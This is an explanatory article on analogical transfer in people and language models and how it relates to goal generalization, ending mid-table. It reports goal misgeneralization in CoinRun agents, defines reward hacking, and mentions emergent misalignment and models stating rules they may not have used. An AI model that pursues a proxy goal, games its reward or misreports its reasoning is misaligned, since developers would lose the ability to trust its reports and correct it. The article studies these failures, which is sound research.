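# Structural transfer across domains in language models and how it relates to goal generalization

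## What are structural transfer and goal generalization?

Structural transfer means using a pattern of relations, learned or shown in one situation, to do better in another situation that has the same pattern but looks different. *Transfer of Learning* (Perkins and Salomon, 1992) gives the example of arteries and electrical power networks, which both branch to deliver something to points throughout a region. Someone who understands arteries can use that understanding on the power network, although blood and electricity have little in common.

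Goal generalization refers to which goal a trained system pursues in situations unlike those it was trained on. A system can keep all its skills in a new situation but use them for something its developers never intended.

Psychologists have studied transfer in people for more than a century, and researchers now also study it in language models. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

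### The solar system and the atom

Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom can be compared to the solar system, with the nucleus as the sun and the electrons as the planets. Gentner (1983) used this comparison in *Structure-Mapping* to work out which facts people carry over from one system to the other.

People easily carry over some facts about the solar system to Rutherford's model of the atom. The planets revolve around the sun, which attracts them and is more massive than they are, and the electron is related to the nucleus in the same ways. People don't carry over other facts, such as the sun's yellow color.

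Gentner distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). An analogy drops attributes and carries over relations, but not all of them. In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, "more massive than" carries over because it belongs to a system of connected relations, while "hotter than" does not. Mass, distance, attraction and motion constrain one another through the law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to mm′/R² (the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance). If the attraction between sun and planet weakened, the distance between them would grow, and if the planet were the more massive of the two, the sun would revolve around it. The electrical force in the atom has the same form, qq′/R², with charges in place of masses, and temperature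 appears in neither formula. Gentner calls this preference for interconnected relations the systematicity principle.

Relational structure is the pattern of relations among the parts of a situation, regardless of what the parts are. Surface features are everything that can change while those relations stay the same. *GEB-Bench* (2026), a test for AI models that handle both images and text, similarly describes analogy as keeping a relational pattern "across changes in objects, wording, or visual appearance". A match can also rest on surface features alone. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) gives the example of someone who links the sun to the nucleus because both are round and bright, which doesn't explain how an atom holds together.

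The source is the situation that supplies the structure, and the target is the one that receives it. Using a source takes two steps. A student trying to understand the atom first has to think of the solar system, which psychologists call retrieval, and then match the sun to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons, which is mapping. Either step can fail on its own. For example, a student who never thinks of the solar system may easily map it onto the atom once a teacher mentions it.

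### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is transfer to a situation that closely resembles the source. Perkins and Salomon describe a garage mechanic who repairs the engine of a new car model, which is built much like earlier engines. Far transfer is transfer to a situation that looks remote from the source and resembles it only in relational structure. Their example is a chess player who applies the principle "take control of the center" to politics or investment.

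There is no scale for measuring how near or far a transfer is. Perkins and Salomon call near and far intuitive notions that resist precise definition, and they give the example of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves rings of different sizes among three pegs under fixed rules. Psychologists have retold it as a story about three monsters who pass crystal globes to one another under logically equivalent rules. The two versions have nearly identical structures but no surface details in common, so transfer between them can count as near or far depending on whether one looks at the structure or the details. Under the definitions used here it is far transfer, because only the relational structure is shared. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) lists nine dimensions along which a new situation can differ from the old one. It attributes the long dispute over whether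 far transfer happens to researchers comparing results from different dimensions as if they were the same thing, and it argues that a single figure for the size of far transfer is misguided.

### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training means adjusting these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training.

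In pretraining, the network processes a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts how each passage continues. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

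Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of helpful answers or, for an image model, medical images. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an output and receives a score called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method does not need example answers. For language models, the reward often reflects which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer and set the reward.

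A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike those met in training. For a language model, this depends on the training stage, since pretraining data is far more varied than fine-tuning data. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, is an example of a goal generalizing as developers would have wanted. It was fine-tuned to follow instructions in English, and it then also followed instructions in French. French was outside the fine-tuning data for that task, though the model would have seen it when pretraining on internet text. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes this as a sign that the model had learned some representation of obedience that held across languages.

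### Two ways to fail: the CoinRun experiment

Out of distribution, a system can lose its skill, or keep it and pursue the wrong goal. The best-known demonstration of the difference dates from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and used a small network that played one video game from the pixels on the screen.

The game is CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced as a simpler relative of platform games like *Sonic*. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles that kill it on contact. The only reward comes from touching a single coin at the far right. A program can generate any number of levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few routes.

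In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. At test time, they changed only the coin's position, placing it at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

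In training, "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same behaviour and earned the same reward, so training could not distinguish between them. "Go right" was a proxy goal, one that leads to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but to different behaviour elsewhere. The resulting failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. An agent can instead lose its skill at the same game, which Langosco and colleagues illustrate in their slides by altering the contrast of the picture the agent receives so that it can no longer play. In their experiments, they counted a run as a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level.

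Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task. In CoinRun, the reward was the one the designers intended, and the agent scored poorly on it during testing.

"Goal" here describes behaviour, and several descriptions may fit the same behaviour. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. Agents of this type also contain a "critic", which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the learning of the part that acts. Oddly, the critic's estimates fit a different goal. They were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

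Counting coins alone would have hidden much of this. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. Without that baseline, the trained agent's result would look like partial success. The small difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Varying the coin's position during training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

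The remedy is less simple when nobody knows which situations to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in one corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in a fraction α of the training mazes, rewards range from 0 to 1, and training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop with a mouse that always runs to the corner. The paper's alternative is to let an adversary choose the mazes where the mouse's reward falls furthest below the best possible. For a mouse that always runs to the corner, those are the mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In the paper's experiments, this made goal misgeneralization less common but did not always eliminate it.

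A language model's fine-tuning data can also fit more than one goal. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trained models on synthetic documents about a "Model Spec", a statement of how a model should behave. Two models could then learn different values from identical fine-tuning, depending on which Spec their documents described, so the fine-tuning data alone did not determine those values.

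### Why the two might be linked

In CoinRun, the agent's skill transferred but the intended goal did not. This raises the question of what would happen if a system's skills transferred much further, including to situations that share only relational structure with anything it had seen before. There are three competing answers.

Better transfer may lead a model to pursue a wrong goal in more situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues this using an agent that plans with two learned components, one that predicts which state will follow from an action and one that rates how good that state is. Better predictions should make the agent more competent in new situations, but if the ratings are systematically wrong, better predictions also make it more effective at reaching the wrong states. By the same reasoning, a model that recognized one relational structure in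 a hospital, a law office and a software project could pursue the same mistaken goal in all of them, where a weaker model would have got stuck. Langosco and colleagues consider competent pursuit of a wrong goal more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent causes only accidents. Some who expect wrong goals to spread this way point to emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that appears in some language models after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples.

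The opposite hypothesis is that better transfer helps a system find the intended goal. Training examples are consistent with many goals, and a system that recognizes the examples' shared underlying structure may be more likely to learn the goal its developers intended. The blog post *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) makes the related argument that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. People constantly discuss their values, so pretraining text contains plenty of material for learning them. The post acknowledges that a system that optimizes hard against a learned judge of outcomes may still find outcomes the judge wrongly rates highly. Consistent with the hypothesis, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, even within a single domain, improved a model's conduct in seemingly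 unrelated domains.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a model that can represent the intended goal will also act on it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that it may not, because the training algorithm selects the model's goals and favours those that fit the training signal and are simple to represent, whether or not the developers would endorse them.

Structural transfer and goal generalization may also be unrelated after accounting for general ability, which raises a model's score on almost any test. Larger models with more training tend to do better at most things, so scores for both could rise together even if neither affects the other. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that chat models' scores on benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlate closely with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them.

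Some evidence suggests that finding the right goal is separate from skill. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, gave 14 models vague requests from a simulated user and let them ask questions before committing to a task. On shopping tasks with full instructions, the models all scored between 81.1% and 88.4%. With vague requests, they identified the intended product among 15 candidates in about 8% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. This experiment bears on the hypothesis only indirectly, because the goal belonged to a user in a conversation and was not one the model had acquired in training.

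Transfer could spread some wrong goals and correct others in the same system, and it would then matter which effect is larger. The hypotheses make different predictions for models of equal general ability. If transfer mainly spreads wrong goals, the models that transfer structure best should pursue unintended goals in the widest range of new situations. If transfer mainly helps to identify the intended goal, those models should pursue them in the narrowest range. If general ability explains the whole connection, skill at structural transfer should not predict anything about the models' goals.

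## What do experiments on people show about far transfer?

Schools once justified teaching Latin and geometry by claiming that these subjects strengthened the mind in general. In 1901, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments that contradicted this claim. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles until they improved, and then estimated the areas of larger figures and other shapes. Their gains on the new figures were smaller and uneven, even though the task was almost the same. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice in one mental function rarely improves another to the same degree, and that it helps only to the extent that the two share particular elements.

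People hope for similar transfer from brain-training programs, and the evidence is similar too. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) pooled 87 publications on working memory training, in which people practise holding information in mind while using it. The training improved performance on similar memory tasks. It did not convincingly improve intelligence scores, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some kind of training. Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2019) combined earlier meta-analyses, including some on video games, music and chess. They estimated that the effect on skills unlike those trained was about zero after correcting for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results.

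All these studies asked whether practice strengthens a general ability. Structural transfer is narrower because it concerns one pattern of relations. To test it, psychologists teach people a solution in one setting and then give them a problem with the same structure in another.

### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). They used a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

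Before attempting the problem, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a dictator's fortress. Roads radiate from the fortress, and the dictator has mined them so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. The general therefore divides his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and captures the fortress when they converge on it.

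The table gives the percentage of students in three of the experiments who thought of converging rays, including those whose solutions were incomplete.

| What the students received | Without a hint | With a hint to use the story |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 8% | not applicable |
| The fortress story, which they could reread | not tested | 76% |
| The fortress story, memorized along with two unrelated stories | 20% | 92% |
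| The fortress story, memorized alone | 41% | 76% (the same students, after a later hint) |

The experiment with two unrelated stories separates retrieval from mapping most clearly. Students with and without the hint remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling an average of 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. But 12 of the 15 students without the hint said it had not occurred to them to use any of the stories. Three of the 15 found the solution, but two of these gave incomplete versions and said they had not considered the stories, so perhaps only one student had made the connection. Students given the hint were told only that one of the stories might help. They still had to work out which one and how it corresponded to the problem, and 11 of the 12 did.

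These groups were small, but the pattern held across experiments. Pedone et al. (2001) give typical success rates of about 10% with no story and 30% with the story alone, with roughly another 50% of people succeeding after a hint. By those figures, more than half of the people who could apply the story needed a hint to do so.

Students also carried over specific solutions in another of the 1980 experiments, which changed the story's ending. When the general used a road that the dictator had left open for supplies, seven out of ten students suggested sending the rays through an open passage, usually the esophagus, compared with 20% of the other students. When the general dug a tunnel, eight out of ten proposed an operation to clear a path, although the problem ruled out operating.

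People also transferred bad solutions. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to devise their own plan for the general before they saw the tumour problem. Of the 24 who had him send small groups one after another down a single road, ten later suggested spreading the ray treatment out over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading out the treatment cannot work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The students had been free to write down ideas they didn't believe in, so some may have seen the flaw. Still, the result is a small example of people using a shared structure to carry a mistake from one domain to another.

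### What corresponds to what

In Gentner's structure-mapping theory, relations take priority over attributes, and connected systems of relations take priority over isolated ones. The correspondence must also be one-to-one, so each part of the source corresponds to only one part of the target.

The fortress corresponds to the tumour because each is surrounded by something worth preserving and someone wants to overcome it. The two have few attributes in common, but the mapping doesn't depend on shared attributes. In the same way, the general corresponds to the doctor, the army to the rays, and the small groups of soldiers to the weak rays.

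Gick and Holyoak point out a flaw in the analogy, which breaks the rule of one-to-one correspondence. In the story, the mines would destroy the army, whereas in the problem, the rays would destroy the healthy tissue. The army corresponds to the rays, but the army suffers the damage and the rays cause it. A solver can get around this by describing both obstacles more abstractly, as the inability to send the full force along a single path. The solver also has to supply the idea that many paths lead to the tumour, which the problem never mentions. Several students said that the image of the spokes had helped them here.

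The connected system in this pair is a chain of reasons. Overcoming the target takes the full force, but sending it all along one path does unacceptable harm, so the force has to be divided and brought together at the target. The dictator's harsh rule is not part of this chain, so it can be dropped.

One of the 1980 experiments bears on the preference for connected systems, although it predates Gentner's 1983 paper. Some students read a version in which the general again divides his troops and sends them down all the roads to the fortress, but does so because he has to stage a parade that the whole country can see and hear. With a hint, 49% of these students found the converging rays, compared with 76% of those who read the original story. The matching reasons in the original evidently helped. But only 8% of students found the solution without a story, so many people seem to have copied the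 general's manoeuvre without a full match between the two problems.

### Why people overlook a source they could use

Retrieval is harder than mapping because the person has only the target to work from. According to Novick and Holyoak (1991), people take in various features of a problem as they read it, and these features then cue memories of earlier problems. A doctor, a patient and a tumour are good cues for medical knowledge but poor cues for a story about soldiers. Convergence would be a much better cue for the story, but it is part of the solution the person has yet to find.

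The way people store the source also matters. Gick and Holyoak suggest that students who memorize a story for a recall test may store it in too much detail, which hides what it has in common with the tumour problem. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983), they tried to make people store the structure of a single story by asking them to summarize it, telling them its principle, or adding a diagram. None of this helped much, but giving people two stories to compare worked better. In the second story, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw buckets of water on it at once. People who read both stories solved the tumour problem more often, with and without a hint, and the better their written comparison captured the shared principle, the more likely they were to succeed. FORRT's entry on this paper in an online atlas of replications lists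 one repeat of the work, from 2023, as successful. Adding a statement of the principle to a pair of stories again improved transfer.

In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) tested whether two stories help simply because there are more of them. They gave two groups of 19 students the same two stories and asked only one group to compare them. Before a hint, 47% of the comparison group solved the problem, against 16% of the other group. After a hint, the totals were 68% and 74%, respectively. Comparing the stories seems to have helped people think of them, but once reminded, both groups could apply them about equally well. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparing examples the best-established way to promote transfer of this kind.

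But this benefit was easily lost. When Catrambone and Holyoak had students fill in an unrelated questionnaire for half an hour between the stories and the problem, only 11% of those who had compared the stories solved it without a hint. After a week, only 7% did. Neither rate was clearly above the roughly 10% expected without a story. With a hint, the total who solved it across all students rose to 65% after half an hour and 42% after a week, so many of them still had the knowledge they needed. Later experiments improved transfer without a hint after a week's delay, but only by using three stories instead of two, asking detailed questions about the principle, and rewording the tumour problem to emphasize a feature it shared with the stories.

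More recent work also suggests that what helps mapping does not necessarily help retrieval. In *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving*, Hashemi and Tubau (2025) gave 128 students the fortress story with or without its sentences about the central fortress and the roads radiating from it. Before a hint, 5% of one group and 6% of the other solved the tumour problem, so the spatial wording made no difference. After the hint, a further 31% of those who had read the spatial version solved it, compared with 14% of the others.

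Transfer without a hint was much more common when Hashemi and Tubau asked another 80 students to invent a problem that could be solved in the same way as the general's. Afterwards, 63% of those with the spatial version and 43% of those with the other version solved the tumour problem. These students were in a separate experiment, so the comparison with the earlier groups is not randomized, but the difference is very large.

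### Do surface features dominate reminding?

Many psychologists concluded from results like these that surface features largely determine what people are reminded of. Other studies directly compared the effects of surface and structural similarity. In one by Jamrozik and Gentner, a description of how melting ice and rising temperatures reinforce each other reminded people of an unrelated piece of environmental science more often than it reminded them of the feedback between a microphone and a speaker, which has the same structure.

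Recent experiments have challenged this conclusion. Raynal, Clément and Sander (2024), in *The role of surface and structural similarities*, showed 129 people six short video clips and, after a five-minute break, a new one. In one version, the new clip showed a guest at a birthday party who finds a hair on her slice of cake and gives the slice to someone else so that she can take the last clean one. Among the earlier clips, the structural match showed a student passing a wobbly chair to a classmate and taking the last good one. The clip with a similar setting showed a couple celebrating their anniversary with a cake. Of the 113 people who recalled exactly one clip, 72% recalled the structural match and 19% recalled the clip with the similar setting.

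The surface match was strong enough to remember. When the researchers replaced the structural match with a clip that lacked the shared structure, 88% of people who recalled a single clip recalled the surface match, the anniversary clip.

In *Bridging the "retrieval gap"* (2026), Raynal, Clément and colleagues had students read short anecdotes about familiar kinds of situation, such as pretending to like a gift, and report any memories of their own that came to mind. When the details were typical (the gift was a sweater), most of the memories shared both the structure and the setting of the anecdote. When the details were unusual (the gift was a pen for university), memories that shared only the structure averaged 0.46 per anecdote, and memories that shared only surface features averaged 0.04.

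Familiarity may explain why the two sets of findings differ. Most people already have a category for pretending to like a gift, but not for many weak forces converging on one point. Expertise seems to have a similar effect. *A Special Issue Introduction* (Little and Bjork, 2026) describes a classic study in which physics graduate students recognized problems that relied on the same principle, while undergraduates were misled by superficial similarities. On this view, a shared structure can remind people of an earlier situation if they know the structure well enough to notice it in the new one.

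However, Trench and colleagues found that a new story more often reminded people of stories that shared its objects and a few isolated relations than of stories that shared its structure, even when the structure was familiar. Raynal and colleagues reply that these supposed surface matches also shared some structure with the new story. They may be right, but almost any result favoring surface features could be explained away like this unless researchers agree beforehand on how much structure each pair of stories shares.

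In both of Raynal's studies, participants knew they were supposed to report a memory. Someone working on the tumour problem without a hint has no such instruction and may never search their memory for a similar case. The newer experiments are therefore good evidence about which memory people retrieve when they are looking for one, but weaker evidence about whether they will look.

### Lessons for designing a test

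A test of transfer needs a baseline, the success rate of comparable participants who never saw the source. Without one, the 20% who solved the tumour problem after memorizing three stories would look like evidence of modest transfer, when most of them may have found the solution by chance. Rates from other studies are a poor substitute because they vary widely. With the full fortress story and a hint, 76% of students found the solution in the 1980 experiment, but only 36% did in Hashemi and Tubau's online version. A baseline is even more important for language models, whose pretraining data may have included Duncker's problem and its solution.

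The test should also include a condition without a hint. Each person can be tested both with and without the hint if it is given only after a first attempt, as in several of these experiments. A letter-string puzzle such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" presents the source next to the target, so it can measure mapping but not retrieval.

Distractor sources make retrieval more realistic, because the relevant case is rarely the only thing a person has just read. In the 1980 experiments, 43% of students succeeded unprompted when they memorized only the fortress story, and 20% did when they memorized two others as well, but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant. An irrelevant story adds to the load on memory, while one that resembles the target on the surface, like the anniversary cake, can also lead people to the wrong source. *Competition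 in Analogical Transfer* used another kind of distractor, pairing a story that suggested converging rays with one that suggested sending the rays through an open passage.

Researchers should state in which respects the target is far from the source. *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, by Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, gives nine dimensions on which the two can differ. Six concern context, which Little and Bjork list as the knowledge domain, the physical setting, the time elapsed, the purpose of the activity, the social setting and the modality, such as speech or writing. The other three concern what transfers: the type of skill, how improvement is measured, and how much the person has to remember unaided.

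By these standards, the fortress experiments are far in one respect and near in most others. War and medicine are very different domains, but the students usually encountered both in writing, in the same room and within the same hour. When Catrambone and Holyoak kept the domains the same but added a delay and an unrelated task, unprompted transfer disappeared. "Far transfer" between the same two domains may therefore cover very different distances in a language model, depending on whether the model uses a story from earlier in its prompt or something it learned in training.

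## How can a test separate relational structure from surface features?

Someone who solves the tumour problem after reading about the fortress may have used the structure the two share, but a source usually resembles its target in several ways, and any of them could have helped. Researchers can find out which did by varying structure and surface features independently and comparing all the combinations in a crossed, or factorial, design.

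### The crossed design

For the tumour problem, this would take four source stories. A story about doctors who break up a kidney stone with weak sound waves from many directions shares both structure and surface features with the target. The fortress story shares only the structure. A story about a surgeon who calms a nervous patient shares only surface features, and one about a gardener choosing seeds shares neither. Each participant, or each new conversation with a language model, gets one story and then the problem.

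The success rates in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Same surface | Different surface | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Different structure | 35% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Average | 57.5% | 35% | |

The structure effect is the difference between the row averages, 65 − 27.5 = 37.5 percentage points. The surface effect is the difference between the column averages, 57.5 − 35 = 22.5 points.

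The interaction measures how much the benefit of shared structure depends on whether surface features also match. Sharing structure adds 45 points when they match (80 − 35) and 30 points when they don't (50 − 20), so the interaction is 15 points. We would expect this pattern if surface resemblance reminds solvers of a source whose structure they can then use.

Structure alone adds 30 points, which is the measure of far transfer here. Surface features alone add 15, and having both adds another 15. A researcher who compared only the kidney stone story with the gardener story would find a gap of 60 points and might credit all of it to structure.

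Interactions need more caution than the two main effects because they can depend on the choice of scale and take more data to detect. Here, shared structure multiplies the success rate by about 2.3 when the surface matches and by 2.5 when it doesn't, so in relative terms the interaction is small and in the opposite direction. With 100 independent attempts per story, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 points for the structure effect and 18 for the interaction, so an experiment of that size could easily miss a real interaction of 15 points.

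A fifth group with no story is also useful, because an irrelevant or misleading story may hurt performance. The crossed design shows how much structural or surface resemblance helps when the other is absent, whereas the video experiments by Raynal and colleagues show which has more influence when the two conflict.

### The improvement ratio

When solvers can try repeatedly, the number of attempts they need says more than whether they eventually succeed. The improvement ratio is the share of attempts that a source saves:

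improvement ratio = (baseline attempts − transfer attempts) / baseline attempts

Baseline attempts are the average number needed without a source, and transfer attempts are the average number needed with one. A drop from 20 attempts to 15 gives a ratio of 25%, and a negative ratio means that solvers needed more attempts with the source.

The ratio is misleading when the baseline is close to the best possible. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses it for OpenLock, a puzzle in which the solver looks for three ways to open a door and therefore needs at least three attempts. People went from 20.66 attempts to 13.85, a ratio of 33.0%, and the model Gemini 3 Flash went from 9.08 to 7.33, a ratio of 19.3%. But the model could save only about six attempts, while people could save almost 18. As a share of the attempts that could be saved, the gap is smaller, with improvements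 of 39% for people and 29% for the model. A solver with a baseline of four attempts could never score above 25% on the original ratio, even with perfect transfer.

Subtracting the minimum from the baseline only partly solves the problem, and a harder puzzle is a better solution. If a solver's baseline were 3.2 attempts, saving a tenth of an attempt would still count as a 50% improvement after the subtraction.

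The ratio alone also cannot separate structure from surface features. If the baseline group has no source, the saving may come from anything in the source, including a demonstration of what a solution looks like. A better baseline would use a source with a different structure. When the source is a whole training domain instead of one example, researchers use other measures, such as the Transferability Index.

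### Why a right answer is not enough

Both measures count successes, but solvers can succeed for the wrong reasons. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish performance from competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well by cheating, or fail out of anxiety despite knowing the material. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single test can neither establish a capacity nor rule it out.

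A good example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, a simpler set from 2023, groups such puzzles under 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 test grids in total.

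Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave these tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the results are more useful for what they show about testing than as a measure of current ability. In the text version, each grid was a table of digits that stood for colors. The models had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words.

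The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three groups. Intended rules captured the concept the puzzle was designed to test, unintended rules fitted all the examples in some other way, and wrong rules did not fit them. Pairs of researchers who independently sorted 192 of the rules agreed about 85% of the time.

Given the puzzles as text, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People, who saw the puzzles as pictures, got 73%. The table shows which rules were used to produce the correct grids. It leaves out the 19% of people's correct grids whose rules the researchers could not classify.

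| | o3, text | People, pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grids | 77.1% | 73% |
| Of these, intended rule | 68.4% | 91.1% |
| Of these, unintended rule | 22.4% | 3.9% |
| Of these, wrong rule | 9.2% | 5.0% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all tasks on which a solver found the right grid with the intended rule. This was about 53% for o3. For people, it was about 67% if the intended rule was as common among the unclassified rules as among the others, and at least 54% even if none of the unclassified rules was the intended one. By this measure, o3 no longer has its four-point lead over people.

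In one of the puzzles, the answer is the color in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to return the second smallest of the digits that occur least often. This produced the correct grid, but the rule doesn't use position. It depends instead on the numerical order of the digits, which is a surface feature because the designers could have assigned any digit to any color. Both rules fit the puzzle's examples, just as "get the coin" and "go right" both fit the training levels in CoinRun.

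A model may not have used the rule it stated. The grids matched the stated rules in more than 90% of cases, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the rules produced the grids. The researchers also ran a subset of the tasks three times, and a model's stated rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

The models' scores fell sharply when they received pictures instead of digits. o3 got 5.6% of the grids right without programming tools and 29.2% with them. It was much better at stating the rules, and about 30% of its rules were the intended ones even without tools. Many errors came from misjudging the size of the grid or the position of an object. Accuracy therefore overstated o3's grasp of the concepts on text and understated it on pictures.

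Formatting can also hide competence. Claude's score on text rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if grids with the right contents count even when their format is wrong. Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" to mean the mistake of treating every failure as a lack of competence when something incidental to the task may have caused it.

### Using the same rule more than once

Sorting rules by hand is slow and takes judgment. Another way to expose a rule that worked by luck is to have the solver apply it to many test grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested eight reasoning models with publicly available weights, so their results do not cover the strongest proprietary models.

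The best of the eight models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17%. A test with one grid per puzzle would not have revealed this inconsistency.

Still, the model solved all ten grids in 23% of the puzzles, compared with only about 1% if its successes had been spread at random over all the grids. So it probably had a general rule for many of the puzzles. In the 70% that it solved only in part, its rule may have covered only some of the grids, or it may have had the right rule and made a slip, since one wrong cell makes the whole grid count as wrong. Unclear puzzles are an unlikely explanation, because a final check found 99.75% of the puzzles valid.

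The number of examples can also greatly affect test results. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the examples for these puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles, and with 24 examples, it did so in 58.3%. With more examples, fewer rules fit by coincidence. A few misplaced coins in training helped the CoinRun agent in a similar way.

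Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent puzzles internally. A network processes its input in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a list of numbers, so the researchers could measure the distance between two puzzles at any layer. For each puzzle, they chose a second with the same label and a third with a different label, then calculated how often the second was closer to the first than the third was. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

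In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the representations of puzzles with similar layouts were closest together. In later layers, the closest were those of puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring, removing or moving objects. At layer 39, the score was 73.4% for operations, 64.5% for the 16 concepts and 62.5% for layouts. When the researchers compared only puzzles whose grids looked alike, the score for operations was still 71.6%.

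This suggests that the model represents something more abstract than appearance, though closer to what the solver has to do than to a relation such as "inside". A test built around the designers' concepts could therefore miss structure that a model tracks. But the evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not test whether the model relies on this grouping to solve the puzzles.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tests whether a model can use the same rule in different ways. For each puzzle in the original ARC training set, the model has to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent another pair, repair a faulty pair, and find a possible "before" grid for a given "after" grid. Across five models, the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tests was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its ordinary accuracy.

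Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The study also did not give people the five tests, so it is unclear how much their scores would have dropped. Models often contradicted their own rule even when they had written a correct program for it, which is more telling than the drop.

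### Recognizing a structure without matching it

A solver may recognize the structure of two situations separately and still fail to connect them. *GEB-Bench* tests for this with 25 relational patterns, including recursion, symmetry and tiling. In one task, a model sees a picture and chooses which of four stories has the same pattern. In separate questions, it labels the picture and each story by choosing from the same four patterns.

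The first two columns of numbers in the table show how often each model labelled the picture and all four stories correctly, and how often it chose the right story when it had done so. The last two columns cover all the questions and compare the model's direct choices with those of a simple program that picks the story the model gave the same label as the picture.

| Model | Labelled everything correctly | Right story in those cases | Right story, all questions | Right story by comparing labels, all questions |
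|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 76.0% | 71.0% | 84.3% |
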